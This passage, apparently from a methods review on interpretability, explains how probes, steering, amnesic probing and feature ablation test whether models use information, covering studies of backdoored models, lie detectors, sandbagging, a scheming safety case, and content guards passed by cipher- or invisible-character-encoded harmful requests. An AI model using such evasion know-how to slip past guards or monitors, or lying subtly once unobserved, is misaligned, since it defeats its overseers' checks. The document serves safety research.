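A probe can be accurate even if nothing later in the model depends on the information it decodes. That information may be left over from earlier processing, or it may only accompany whatever the model does use. This may not matter for a monitor, which works as long as the signal accompanies the behaviour. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Researchers built a direction from "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it detected the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. But someone who claims that a model lied despite recognising the truth, or who hopes to prevent a behaviour by deleting a direction, needs evidence that the model uses the information.

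To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, researchers change the model's activations and check whether its output changes. Steering adds a direction to the activations. Amnesic probing removes the information that the probe relies on. Feature ablation splits the activations into many components and removes some of them.

| Intervention | What a positive result means | What a null result may mean | Controls |
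|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | A push along this direction can change the output | The model doesn't use the direction, or the layer or strength was wrong | Random directions of equal size; several strengths, both ways; coherent text |
| Amnesic probing | The output depends on something the edit removed | The model doesn't use the information here, some of it survived, or the model has another copy | Equal numbers of random directions; a new probe on the edited activations; probes for other properties |
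| Feature ablation | The output depends on these features in this setting | Other features may carry the same information | Equal numbers of random features; coherent text |

Coherence matters because an edit that garbles the text will change almost any score.

### Reading the next word instead of the decision

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether probes that predict a model's final answer during step-by-step reasoning detect the candidate the model is about to write, rather than a decision it has already made. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial reasoning puzzles with several candidate answers and kept the responses that ended correctly. From the responses that named a wrong candidate before the right one, they took the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the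 next candidate and another of the same design to predict the final answer.

| Model | Next candidate | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

Chance accuracy is higher for the next candidate because that candidate is always a wrong answer here. With K candidates, a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer and guessed among the rest would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time, compared with 1/K for guessing among all of them.

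The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. A probe recovered the answer 18% of the time sixteen tokens before Qwen first wrote it in its conclusion, 39% at four tokens before, and 86% at one token before. An assessor who probed only that last position could mistake information about the next word for a settled decision.

The low score for the final answer might also mean that the probe was too weak to find the answer. To check, Han and colleagues added the vector that represents the right candidate to each activation vector, at several strengths, and retrained the probe.

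| Strength of the planted signal | Accuracy on the final answer |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.975 |
| One tenth | 0.317 |
| One thirtieth | 0.249 |
| None | 0.221 |

The probe could therefore have found a fairly weak signal of this kind, but the control doesn't rule out that the model stores its answer along another direction or in a form this probe can't read. On a public set of logic puzzles, the probe missed even the signal at one tenth strength (scoring 0.177, with chance at 0.173), so its low score for the final answer there is much weaker evidence.

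Han and colleagues found the reverse in a different setup, testing Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning on 467 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own by 23. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe beat the baseline by 40 points. On questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was tracking what the model would say rather than what was true.

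The two setups differed in model, task, positions and probe design, so it is unclear which difference reversed the order. Han and colleagues tried a matched comparison, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the puzzles. They don't count those failures as evidence that the information was missing.

They also ran an exploratory intervention on the puzzles. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate, they replaced its layer 20 activations with those from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The swapped activations clearly influenced the next name, as expected given where they were taken from, but had little visible effect on the final answer.

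### Adding a direction

Steering adds αv to an activation vector h, where v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. The direction can be a probe's weights or a difference of means.

A large enough push in almost any direction may change the output, so the comparison with random directions is essential. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) lists the lack of this comparison as a limitation. Its largest steering effects also came at strengths outside the model's normal range.

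Testing steering at a single strength can mislead, even when the effect looks modest and plausible. In Jayabahu's game, where a model tells allies the truth and lies to rivals, the probe trained on both kinds of trial decoded the true bit perfectly. Steering an instructed Gemma model along that probe's direction raised the share of truthful answers to rivals from 21.1% to 26.4%. At about twice the strength, the share fell back to 21.7%, so someone who had tried only the lower strength could have reported successful steering.

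The probe trained only on allies was much worse at detecting truth, but its direction had a larger effect on the output. The table gives the share of truthful answers to rivals when the true bit was 1, at layer 32 of the same model.

| Direction | Approximate range as the push varied |
|---|---|
| From the probe trained on allies only | 16% to 93% |
| From the probe trained on both | 37% to 52% |

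At some high strengths, the first direction controlled which bit the model named, whether or not that bit was true, even though these figures might suggest that it controls honesty. Pushing one way made the model truthful whenever the bit was 1 and never when it was 0, and pushing the other way did the reverse. Jayabahu found this by reporting trials with each bit value separately, and an overall truthfulness rate could have hidden it.

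If steering has no effect, an assessor should check that the method was able to change the model's output. Han and colleagues tried steering with their answer probe and included a test at the place where the model writes its answer. A working method should have changed the answer there, but none of 400 answers changed. They had decided beforehand that failing this test would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the probe's direction.

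### Removing information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by making a model forget a property. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, with weights w.
2. Delete the part of each activation vector that lies along w, which leaves h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and repeat, until a probe can do no better than always guessing the most common label.
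4. Let the model continue from the edited activations and measure how much worse it performs.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, the early language model from the first section, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Its accuracy was 94% before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
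|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% it would get by always guessing the most common label, but deleting this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample.

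The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much stronger than the evidence that it uses grammatical relations. Deleting parts of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions. Deleting grammatical relations did the most damage, but it removed 738 directions from activation vectors with only 768 dimensions, which leaves little information of any kind. Deleting random directions instead did nearly as much damage.

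Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than they intended. They gave the model the correct label for the deleted property and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the deletion had removed other information too.

The null result for phrase boundaries applies to one layer and one way of running the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, deleting information about where phrases end reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions reduced it to 57.3%. The difference is small, but it suggests that BERT uses this information when the word is hidden.

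A null result can also come from an edit that failed to remove the information. Jayabahu deleted a truth direction from a reward-trained Gemma model and found no change in its behaviour. But a new probe on the edited activations still recovered the information with an AUROC of 1.000, so the experiment hadn't tested how the model behaves without it. Deleting two, four or eight directions at layer 32 lowered the AUROC to about 0.6, still slightly above the limit of about 0.58 that Jayabahu had calculated from shuffled labels. Jayabahu therefore drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

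Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these checks into a score. They train separate probes to inspect the edited activations. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target property, and selectivity measures how well it preserved other properties. (This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.) For an edit that should remove a property with k possible values, completeness is

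c = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ

δ is the distance between the inspecting probe's prediction and an even split. Suppose the property has two values and the probe still gives one of them a probability of 0.9. Then δ = 0.4, and completeness is c = 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is only 0.33 even with a selectivity of 0.95. An edit that barely changes the activations therefore scores poorly even if it leaves everything else intact.

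One study tested six methods for checking whether BERT uses the subject of a sentence being singular or plural to choose between verbs such as "lock" and "locks". No method was reliable at every layer. Methods that changed singular to plural, or the reverse, were far more reliable than methods that tried to delete this information. For evaluation awareness, this would favour replacing "this is a test" with "this is ordinary use" over trying to erase the distinction. However, the evidence comes from an old model and a simple grammatical choice.

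### Ablating separate features

A probe's direction may combine several components, only some of which the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which in this case had 16,384. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from prompt to prompt.

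The researchers told the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They then ranked the features separately by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights and by how much a small change in the feature would affect the difference between the output scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance, and the rank correlation was 0.10.

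They then deleted groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped.

| Features deleted | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 shared by both rankings | 13% |
| 54 shared by both rankings | 27% |
| Probe-only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Every output was still "True" or "False", so the model wasn't producing gibberish, but a one-word task can't show whether it could still write a coherent paragraph.

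The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, probe-only features 8.5% and random features 1.0%. The shared group also has a built-in advantage, because the researchers selected it partly for its influence on the output. But this can't fully explain the difference, since the 16 features that ranked highest on influence alone flipped only 5.4%.

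Deleting the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe-only result doesn't mean that the model ignores what the probe reads. The ranking by direction also didn't account for how active each feature was, so it could favour features that match the probe but are rarely active. When the researchers took activity into account, they found 16 features that flipped 17.6% of answers and moved the probe's score by 40%. The small overlap between the original rankings therefore depends partly on how the researchers measured each feature's importance to the probe.

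Tiwari and colleagues' claim that the shared features carry the probe direction's effect is also doubtful. Deleting these features changed the probe's score by only about 5%, compared with 24% for the probe-only features. Much of the shared features' influence on the output probably comes from parts of them that the probe hardly reads.

None of this made the model more honest. In a test with 800 statements, deleting 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so many more answers could change to "False". But the deletion also changed a larger share of the "True" answers (12%) than of the "False" ones (4%), so it mainly pushed the model towards "False".

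### Causal Tongue-Tie

Sometimes a probe can decode the right answer from a model's activations even though the model's output is wrong. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models yes-or-no questions about short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe only on questions where the story agreed with common sense. On 80 questions where it didn't, the probe recovered the answer supported by the story at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models answered correctly only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

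Recalibrating the output probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B did little to close the gap, so a badly placed cutoff does not fully explain it. But its score rose from 26.3% to 98.8% when the answer format changed from saying whether one thing caused another to choosing which of the two was the cause. The model could express the information, and an assessor could have found this out without a probe.

Ding and Zhang then tested whether Qwen2.5-7B used the direction. They took pairs of commonsense questions with the cause and effect swapped, and found the main direction along which the activations differed. Deleting this direction reduced the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two questions by 96%, while deleting a random direction changed the difference by less than 1%.

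The random control helps but isn't enough, because the deleted direction comes from the differences between paired questions. Deleting it makes their activations more alike, whatever those differences represent. A standard method that deletes everything a linear probe could read about the label reduced the difference in outputs by only 22%. The larger effect of deleting the direction may therefore come partly from wording. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their original labels were partly confounded with the question's format. The test also used 30 pairs of commonsense questions, not the questions on which the probe and the output disagreed.

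Pushing the activations along this direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole activation vector at layer 27 with one from a matching commonsense question had a larger effect, correcting 24 of 42 wrong answers. But these were all yes-or-no questions, so answering at random would correct about half of them. Random replacement vectors corrected far fewer, so the content of the replacement vector clearly mattered. However, a vector from so late in a 28-layer model probably contains the answer to the question it came from. The corrections therefore show that the output depends on the layer-27 vector, but they are weak evidence that the original vector contained the right answer.

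### Effects the model does not normally produce

An intervention can also succeed by making the model do something it doesn't ordinarily do. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen when researchers copy the activations' component along a single direction from one prompt into another.

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, (p, q), and two prompts produce the activations A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0). Only p differs between the prompts, but later parts of the model respond only to q.

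| Part copied from A into B | B afterwards | Change in q |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The part along (1, 1) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| The part along (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Copying everything has no effect on the output, because q stays at 0. Copying only the part along (1, 1) does change the output, because it converts a difference in p, which the model ignores, into a difference in q that would not normally occur. A researcher who saw this change might wrongly conclude that the model uses this direction to tell the prompts apart. Makelov and colleagues found examples in real models, including one in a layer that earlier researchers had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. Some researchers dispute this interpretation and think such directions may reveal real but hidden structure in the model.

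The table also suggests copying the whole activation vector as a control and comparing the effects. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as +1 and −1 add up to 0 here. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the opposite way. When they trained a single direction to change how Qwen2.5-0.5B completed movie reviews, copying that direction at the last layer moved the output three times as far as copying the entire vector. Across the models they tested, most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training goal, so that the direction was trained to match the whole vector's effect instead of to produce the largest effect.

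The problem is worst for directions trained to have a large effect. A difference of means, the usual steering direction, shouldn't produce this excess under simple conditions. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied copying between prompts, so their numbers don't carry over to steering. But their results raise a related possibility for safety training, which nobody has yet tested. An edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour might suppress it through a route the model doesn't normally use, and leave the original route in place.

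## A protocol for claims that survive a change of readout

Interventions can mislead like any other readout, and an assessor who tries several readouts and then chooses among the results can support almost any conclusion. To avoid this, the assessor should settle as much as possible before seeing results. A sensible order of work is:

1. Write down the claim and the decision that depends on it.
2. Fix the readouts, thresholds and criteria for success.
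3. Choose data on which rival explanations predict different results.
4. Run cheap readouts before expensive ones.
5. Add controls on which each readout should succeed and controls on which it should fail.
6. Repeat the test in new contexts.
7. Intervene, if the claim is that the model uses the information.
8. Report every readout, including the failures.

### The claim and the decision

"The model no longer knows dangerous biology" could mean that it won't give the answers, that no probe can decode them, or that further training can't bring them back. Someone who plans to offer the model through a monitored chat service may only need to know whether prompts can get the answers out. Someone who plans to publish the weights also needs to know whether further training can bring them back, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it. The written claim should specify which meaning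 is intended, the model version, the prompts covered, and any tools or memory the model will have.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what happens when these details are missing from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the argument had informed a deployment decision or whether it covered the model's tools and memory. DeepMind's paper also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers supplied a definition that included losses above $1 billion from one incident.

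They also questioned whether the claim was the right one for the decision. DeepMind assumed that severe harm would require stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth, and cost an estimated $2 billion in the UK alone. So even a perfect measurement of Gemini's stealth might not have shown that the model was safe to deploy.

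### Fixing the rules in advance

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tested whether a model represents the path it decides not to take. Gemma-4-31B was given the rules of a small branching graph and chose between two actions. A probe on its activations just before the answer had to identify a state two steps along the rejected branch. Sion fixed the probe, four baselines and the verdict rule beforehand. The hypothesis would pass only if the 95% interval for the probe's advantage over every baseline was above zero, and fewer than 180 usable pairs of graphs would make the result insufficient.

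Sion opened the sealed test data once, and the hypothesis failed. On 293 pairs, the probe was right about both graphs 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice.

Checks before the test had already prevented two mistakes. Sion dropped three other models because they did the task too poorly for a failed probe to be informative. Sion also dropped the original target, the last state on the rejected branch. In all 300 pilot graphs, that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it without following any path.

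Later exploration suggested that the probe was too weak. It couldn't reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so its failure is poor evidence about what Gemma represents. A positive control before the sealed test would have revealed this. Sion reports the exploration separately and leaves the original verdict unchanged.

Chance levels also need checking in advance. In a follow-up, the right answer was B in one graph and C in its partner. Independent guesses would get both right 25% of the time, and Sion first planned to use that as the threshold. But a probe that always gives different answers for the two graphs, in a random order, gets both right 50% of the time. Sion found this problem in simulations before collecting data and switched to accuracy on single graphs, where chance is 50% either way. The probe scored 52.1% (p = 0.18).

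Researchers can also leave evidence that they set their rules before they had results. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for most of its dated protocols, and includes experiments that found nothing or never ran. A hash is convincing only if someone else can confirm when the researchers recorded it.

### Data on which explanations disagree

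The safety of a request can depend on both its words and the accompanying image. Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and dangerous if the food is spoiled. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that probes could often predict the labels in such tests from the image alone or the words alone. On one set of paired requests, a probe had an AUROC of 0.96 when the model saw a blank grey image instead of the photograph.

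They then built groups of four cases, combining a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe the picture and a request to act. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. A rule that reads only the text gives both requests to act the same score, so it can put the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. Its AUROC can still look good. Against the three safe cases, the unsafe one wins two comparisons and ties the third, so the AUROC is

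(1 + 1 + ½) / 3 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups, which no rule using only the text or only the image could do. But a probe given activations from the image and the text processed separately reached 93.0%. The experiment shows that both pieces of information are decodable, but gives much weaker evidence that the model combines them.

### Cheap readouts first

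An assessor can grade answers, examine output scores and change the answer format before training any probe. Villuri and colleagues' small Qwen model answered YES to everything, but they found they could correct its cutoff without labelled answers. They knew half the conclusions were valid, so they placed the cutoff at the median score. Accuracy rose to 81.0%, the same as with a fitted cutoff.

A baseline without the relevant information also takes little work to run. With the premises removed, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. In a second task, the model read a series of moves by an ant and had to judge whether a statement of the ant's final position was correct. The answer could not be inferred from the statement alone.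 On the longer routes, the output scores had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was little signal for either method to detect.

Readouts that need few resources can establish early that a model holds the information. If they don't detect it and the decision depends on its absence, the assessor has to continue to the readouts that need more.

### What to do when readouts disagree

| Pattern | Explanations still open | Next test |
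|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, informative output scores | Badly placed cutoff; unsuitable answer format | Fit a cutoff on separate questions; change the format |
| Uninformative output scores, successful linear probe | The answer doesn't reach the output; the probe detects cues in the text or recognises training items | Train a probe on the text alone; test on new items |
| Linear probe fails, nonlinear probe succeeds | Nonlinear storage; the larger probe combines simpler facts itself or memorises labels | Train a linear probe for each simpler fact; repeat with random labels |
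| Probe succeeds in one setting, fails or reverses in another | The labels coincided with something else; the information moved to another direction | Train on data that separate the two labels; compare frozen and refitted probes |
| Probe succeeds, intervention has no effect | The model doesn't use the information; the edit was too weak or misplaced; the model has another copy | Retrain the probe on the edited activations; make an edit at the same place that should change the output |
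| Prompting and all probes fail, fine-tuning succeeds | Training restored hidden knowledge, taught new facts or taught the test format | Give a never-exposed model the same training, then test both on separate facts |
| Every readout fails | The knowledge is absent; the readouts are weak; each fact is hidden separately; the model resists training | Run the same readouts on a model organism that hides similar knowledge |

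*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a successful probe, but steering at the final token of layer 18 in a Gemma model had no effect. The paper proposes trying layers 14 to 22 and other token positions before drawing a broader conclusion.

### Controls that shrink a result

A content guard is a classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe, usually before another model answers them. Attackers try to get harmful requests past guards by encoding them, for example with a cipher or invisible characters. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, asked whether a guard that lets such a request through has failed to recover its content, or has recovered it and still labeled the request safe. More training on labels might fix the second failure, but it can't help a guard that never recovers the content.

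They trained a linear probe on a guard model's activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless plain-text requests, then applied it unchanged to the same requests in each of 19 encodings. Their ordinary significance test shuffled the labels to estimate how well the probe would do by chance. The table shows how many encodings passed as they added controls.

| Requirement | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
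|---|---|---|
| Beat shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffle labels only among requests of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Also beat the probe's scores on encodings the guard's base model can't decode | 4 | 4 |
| Also pass on requests the probe never saw in plain text | 3 | 4 |

Length mattered because the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and the encodings preserved the difference. The largest early result came from a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a few places along the alphabet. Llama Guard appeared to decode 77% of the harmful requests and blocked none. But its base model couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the 77% was almost certainly a false positive. Zhang, Feng and colleagues warn that the most publishable finding, a high decoding rate with no blocking, is also typical of false positives in this test.

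The guards' verdicts also needed a control. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful requests written with extra accent marks, but it blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text requests that came with the same notice that the text was encoded. The researchers therefore excluded that encoding, which left three encodings for each guard.

They treat an encoding that fails the probe controls as unmeasured rather than "not decoded", because they haven't tested whether the guard decodes it. They also treat any rate measured without such controls as an upper bound. When the probe had seen the requests in plain text, Llama Guard seemed to decode but let through 17 of every 100 requests with invisible characters, and WildGuard 23. On requests the probe had not seen, the numbers fell to 8 and 7. None of these numbers strictly limits what the guards represent, since a linear probe can miss information stored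 in other ways.

Even the counts of 8 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard may be too high. The study's standard rule counts a request as decoded if its score is above those of 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding, so a probe with no information would count 25% of harmful requests as decoded. WildGuard let 29 of 100 through, and 25% of 29 is about 7, so chance alone could account for its whole count. Llama Guard let 17 through, so chance would account for about 4 of its 8. The probe separates harmful from harmless requests overall, but there is little evidence that it does so among the requests the guards let through.

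A probe's score can also look less impressive when compared with its score on another model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe predicted which prompts would produce an unusual kind of response from a 70-billion-parameter model, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.866. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a small model that never responded that way, apparently because the prompts that produced the response in the larger model were more ambiguous than the rest. The larger model's score should therefore be compared with 0.72 rather than with the chance level of 0.5.

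Controls on which a readout should succeed are just as necessary. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues removed the user's request from prompts in two public benchmarks and retrained their probes, which did about as well as before. They first concluded that the probes ignored the request, but the labels in those benchmarks depended only on the image, so the test could not have detected reliance on the request. On pairs with the same image and opposite labels, removing the request cut the AUROC from between 0.87 and 0.96 to exactly 0.5, which showed that the test could detect such reliance. Planting a signal of known strength is another way to check that a test can detect what it is meant to.

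### New contexts

Test items have to differ from training items in every way that could reveal the label. In one image benchmark, 58.5% of the records used a photograph that also appeared in another part of the split, and file size alone was enough to recover every label. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues kept each photograph in only one part of the split, the share of unsafe cases their probe caught fell from 88.0% to 29.9%.

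The probes did even worse when moved to another benchmark. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless cases, probes trained on one benchmark flagged 55% to 80% of harmless cases on another. Resetting the threshold fixed the false alarms, but the probes then caught only 6% to 14% of unsafe cases on average across both directions of transfer, because they no longer reliably ranked unsafe cases above harmless ones.

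### An invented example

Suppose a developer has tried to remove knowledge of certain toxins from a model and wants to publish its weights. An assessor writes 200 four-option questions and obtains a control model with similar general ability that never saw the material. Before testing, the assessor decides to fine-tune both models on separate facts and compare their scores. The knowledge will count as retained if the 95% interval for the difference is entirely above 10 points, and as removed if it is entirely below 5. Any other result is unresolved. These numbers are made up.

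| Readout | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 52 | 26% | 20% to 32% |
| Linear probe, trained on other questions | 60 | 30% | 24% to 36% |
| Model after fine-tuning | 116 | 58% | 51% to 65% |
| Never-exposed control after the same fine-tuning | 62 | 31% | 25% to 37% |

Guessing scores 25%, so neither prompting nor the probe gives clear evidence of knowledge. The probe's interval still allows a modest signal. Fine-tuning changes the picture, and the difference between the two trained models is

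0.58 − 0.31 ± 1.96 √(0.58 × 0.42/200 + 0.31 × 0.69/200) = 0.27 ± 0.09

The interval runs from about 18 to 36 points, so the result meets the criterion for retained knowledge. Both models had the same training, so practice with the test format probably doesn't explain the gap. The best explanation is that the developer's model still held relevant knowledge that the prompts and the probe had not detected.

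If each model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, each extra known answer raises the expected number correct by only 0.75. A 27-point gap then corresponds to retained answers on 36% of the questions (0.27/0.75), rather than 27%, with a range of roughly a quarter to a half.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which questions the assessor wrote. Another fine-tuning run or another split of the facts might give a different gap, so the assessor should repeat the training several times. Some of the 27 points might come from harmless chemistry that the control lacks. The experiment can't show whether a better prompt would have worked, or how useful the answers would be to someone trying to make a toxin.

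This argument depends mostly on the control's score. If the control had scored 52%, the difference would have been 6 points, give or take 10, and the same 58% would have been weak evidence of retained knowledge.

### Why absence needs more evidence

One successful, well-controlled readout can establish that a model holds some information, but to establish that the information is absent, an assessor has to show that every plausible readout failed, that each could have detected the information if it were there, and that the model was performing as well as it could.

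Showing that information is absent also takes more data. Suppose both fine-tuned models in the invented example had scored 31%. With 200 questions, the interval for the difference would have extended 9 points either side of zero, which is too wide to meet the criterion for removal. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 660 questions, and narrowing it to 1 point would take about 16,400.

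Safety cases can require much tighter limits. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives the example of 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each manipulation task. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that takes −ln(0.01)/0.001, or about 4,600 independent attempts per task without one success. Realistic manipulation tests need human participants, so this would be very expensive. The bound also assumes the model isn't sandbagging.

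Several failed readouts are not much stronger evidence than one if they share a weakness. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks DeepMind's argument and lists the doubts that could defeat it. One doubt is that the argument's two inability claims rest on the same kind of substitute test. Another is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a deployed model abilities that the tested version lacked.

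### A clue or a guarantee

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among many in an audit, and the strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. For example, a safety case might need to claim that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control.

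Evidence counts in favour of a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a probe catches 65% of lies and clears 65% of honest answers, in line with the median balanced accuracy of 0.65 that Cooney and colleagues' own probe reached on trained lies. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's denial is a lie, an alarm raises this to

(0.10 × 0.65) / (0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.35) ≈ 17%

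That may justify looking through the model's training data, but it is far from proof. The probe is even less useful for reassurance in a safety case. If the auditor starts with a 50% probability of a lie, a negative result lowers it only to 35%. On lies that came from prompts, the best single-layer probe Cooney and colleagues found for GLM 5.1, a large open model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. If its two error rates were equal, a negative result would lower the probability from 50% to 9%, which is still above the 5% limit. Running the probe again would help only if its errors were independent.

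These calculations also assume that a detector works as well in deployment as in tests. Cooney and colleagues give two further reasons to doubt this. A model that recognises the evaluation could lie obviously during it and more subtly afterwards. Frontier training may also put more pressure on models to evade detection than researchers can reproduce.

The standard of evidence should rise with the possible harm. An auditor can follow up a weak clue and drop it with little harm, but a developer who publishes dangerous weights can't take them back.

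### Reporting what failed

Readers can't judge a successful readout without knowing how many others the assessor tried. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists every prediction fixed in advance, with its outcome. If a clear trend missed its threshold, the paper reports the failed test and the size of the trend, so readers can see the effect without mistaking it for a passed test.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues published a log of 11 claims they made during the project and later withdrew or revised. Four of these claims show the kinds of error involved.

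| Earlier claim | What overturned it |
|---|---|
| The probe is 543 times cheaper than a separate safety check | The calculation mixed timings from different batch sizes; the corrected figure is 409 |
| The probe beats the safety check on every benchmark | A bug had put cases in the wrong parts of the split, and the winner depended on the benchmark |
| In Qwen3-VL, the user's request affects the activations for an image that comes before it | The change came from prompt length; meaningless filler could cause one just as large |
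| The probe ignores the user's request | The labels depended only on the image |

The bug in the split reversed the study's central conclusion. The code had matched a list with two entries per comparison to a list with one, without raising an error. The researchers found the mistake because they had written a second, independent version of the calculation that gave a different result. They had also kept the old tables, so they could show that the conclusion changed because of the bug and not because they preferred a different answer.

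The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove when they fixed each analysis rule, so they call the rules "recorded criteria". The log shows which claims changed and why, but readers still have to trust that the final rules came before the final results.
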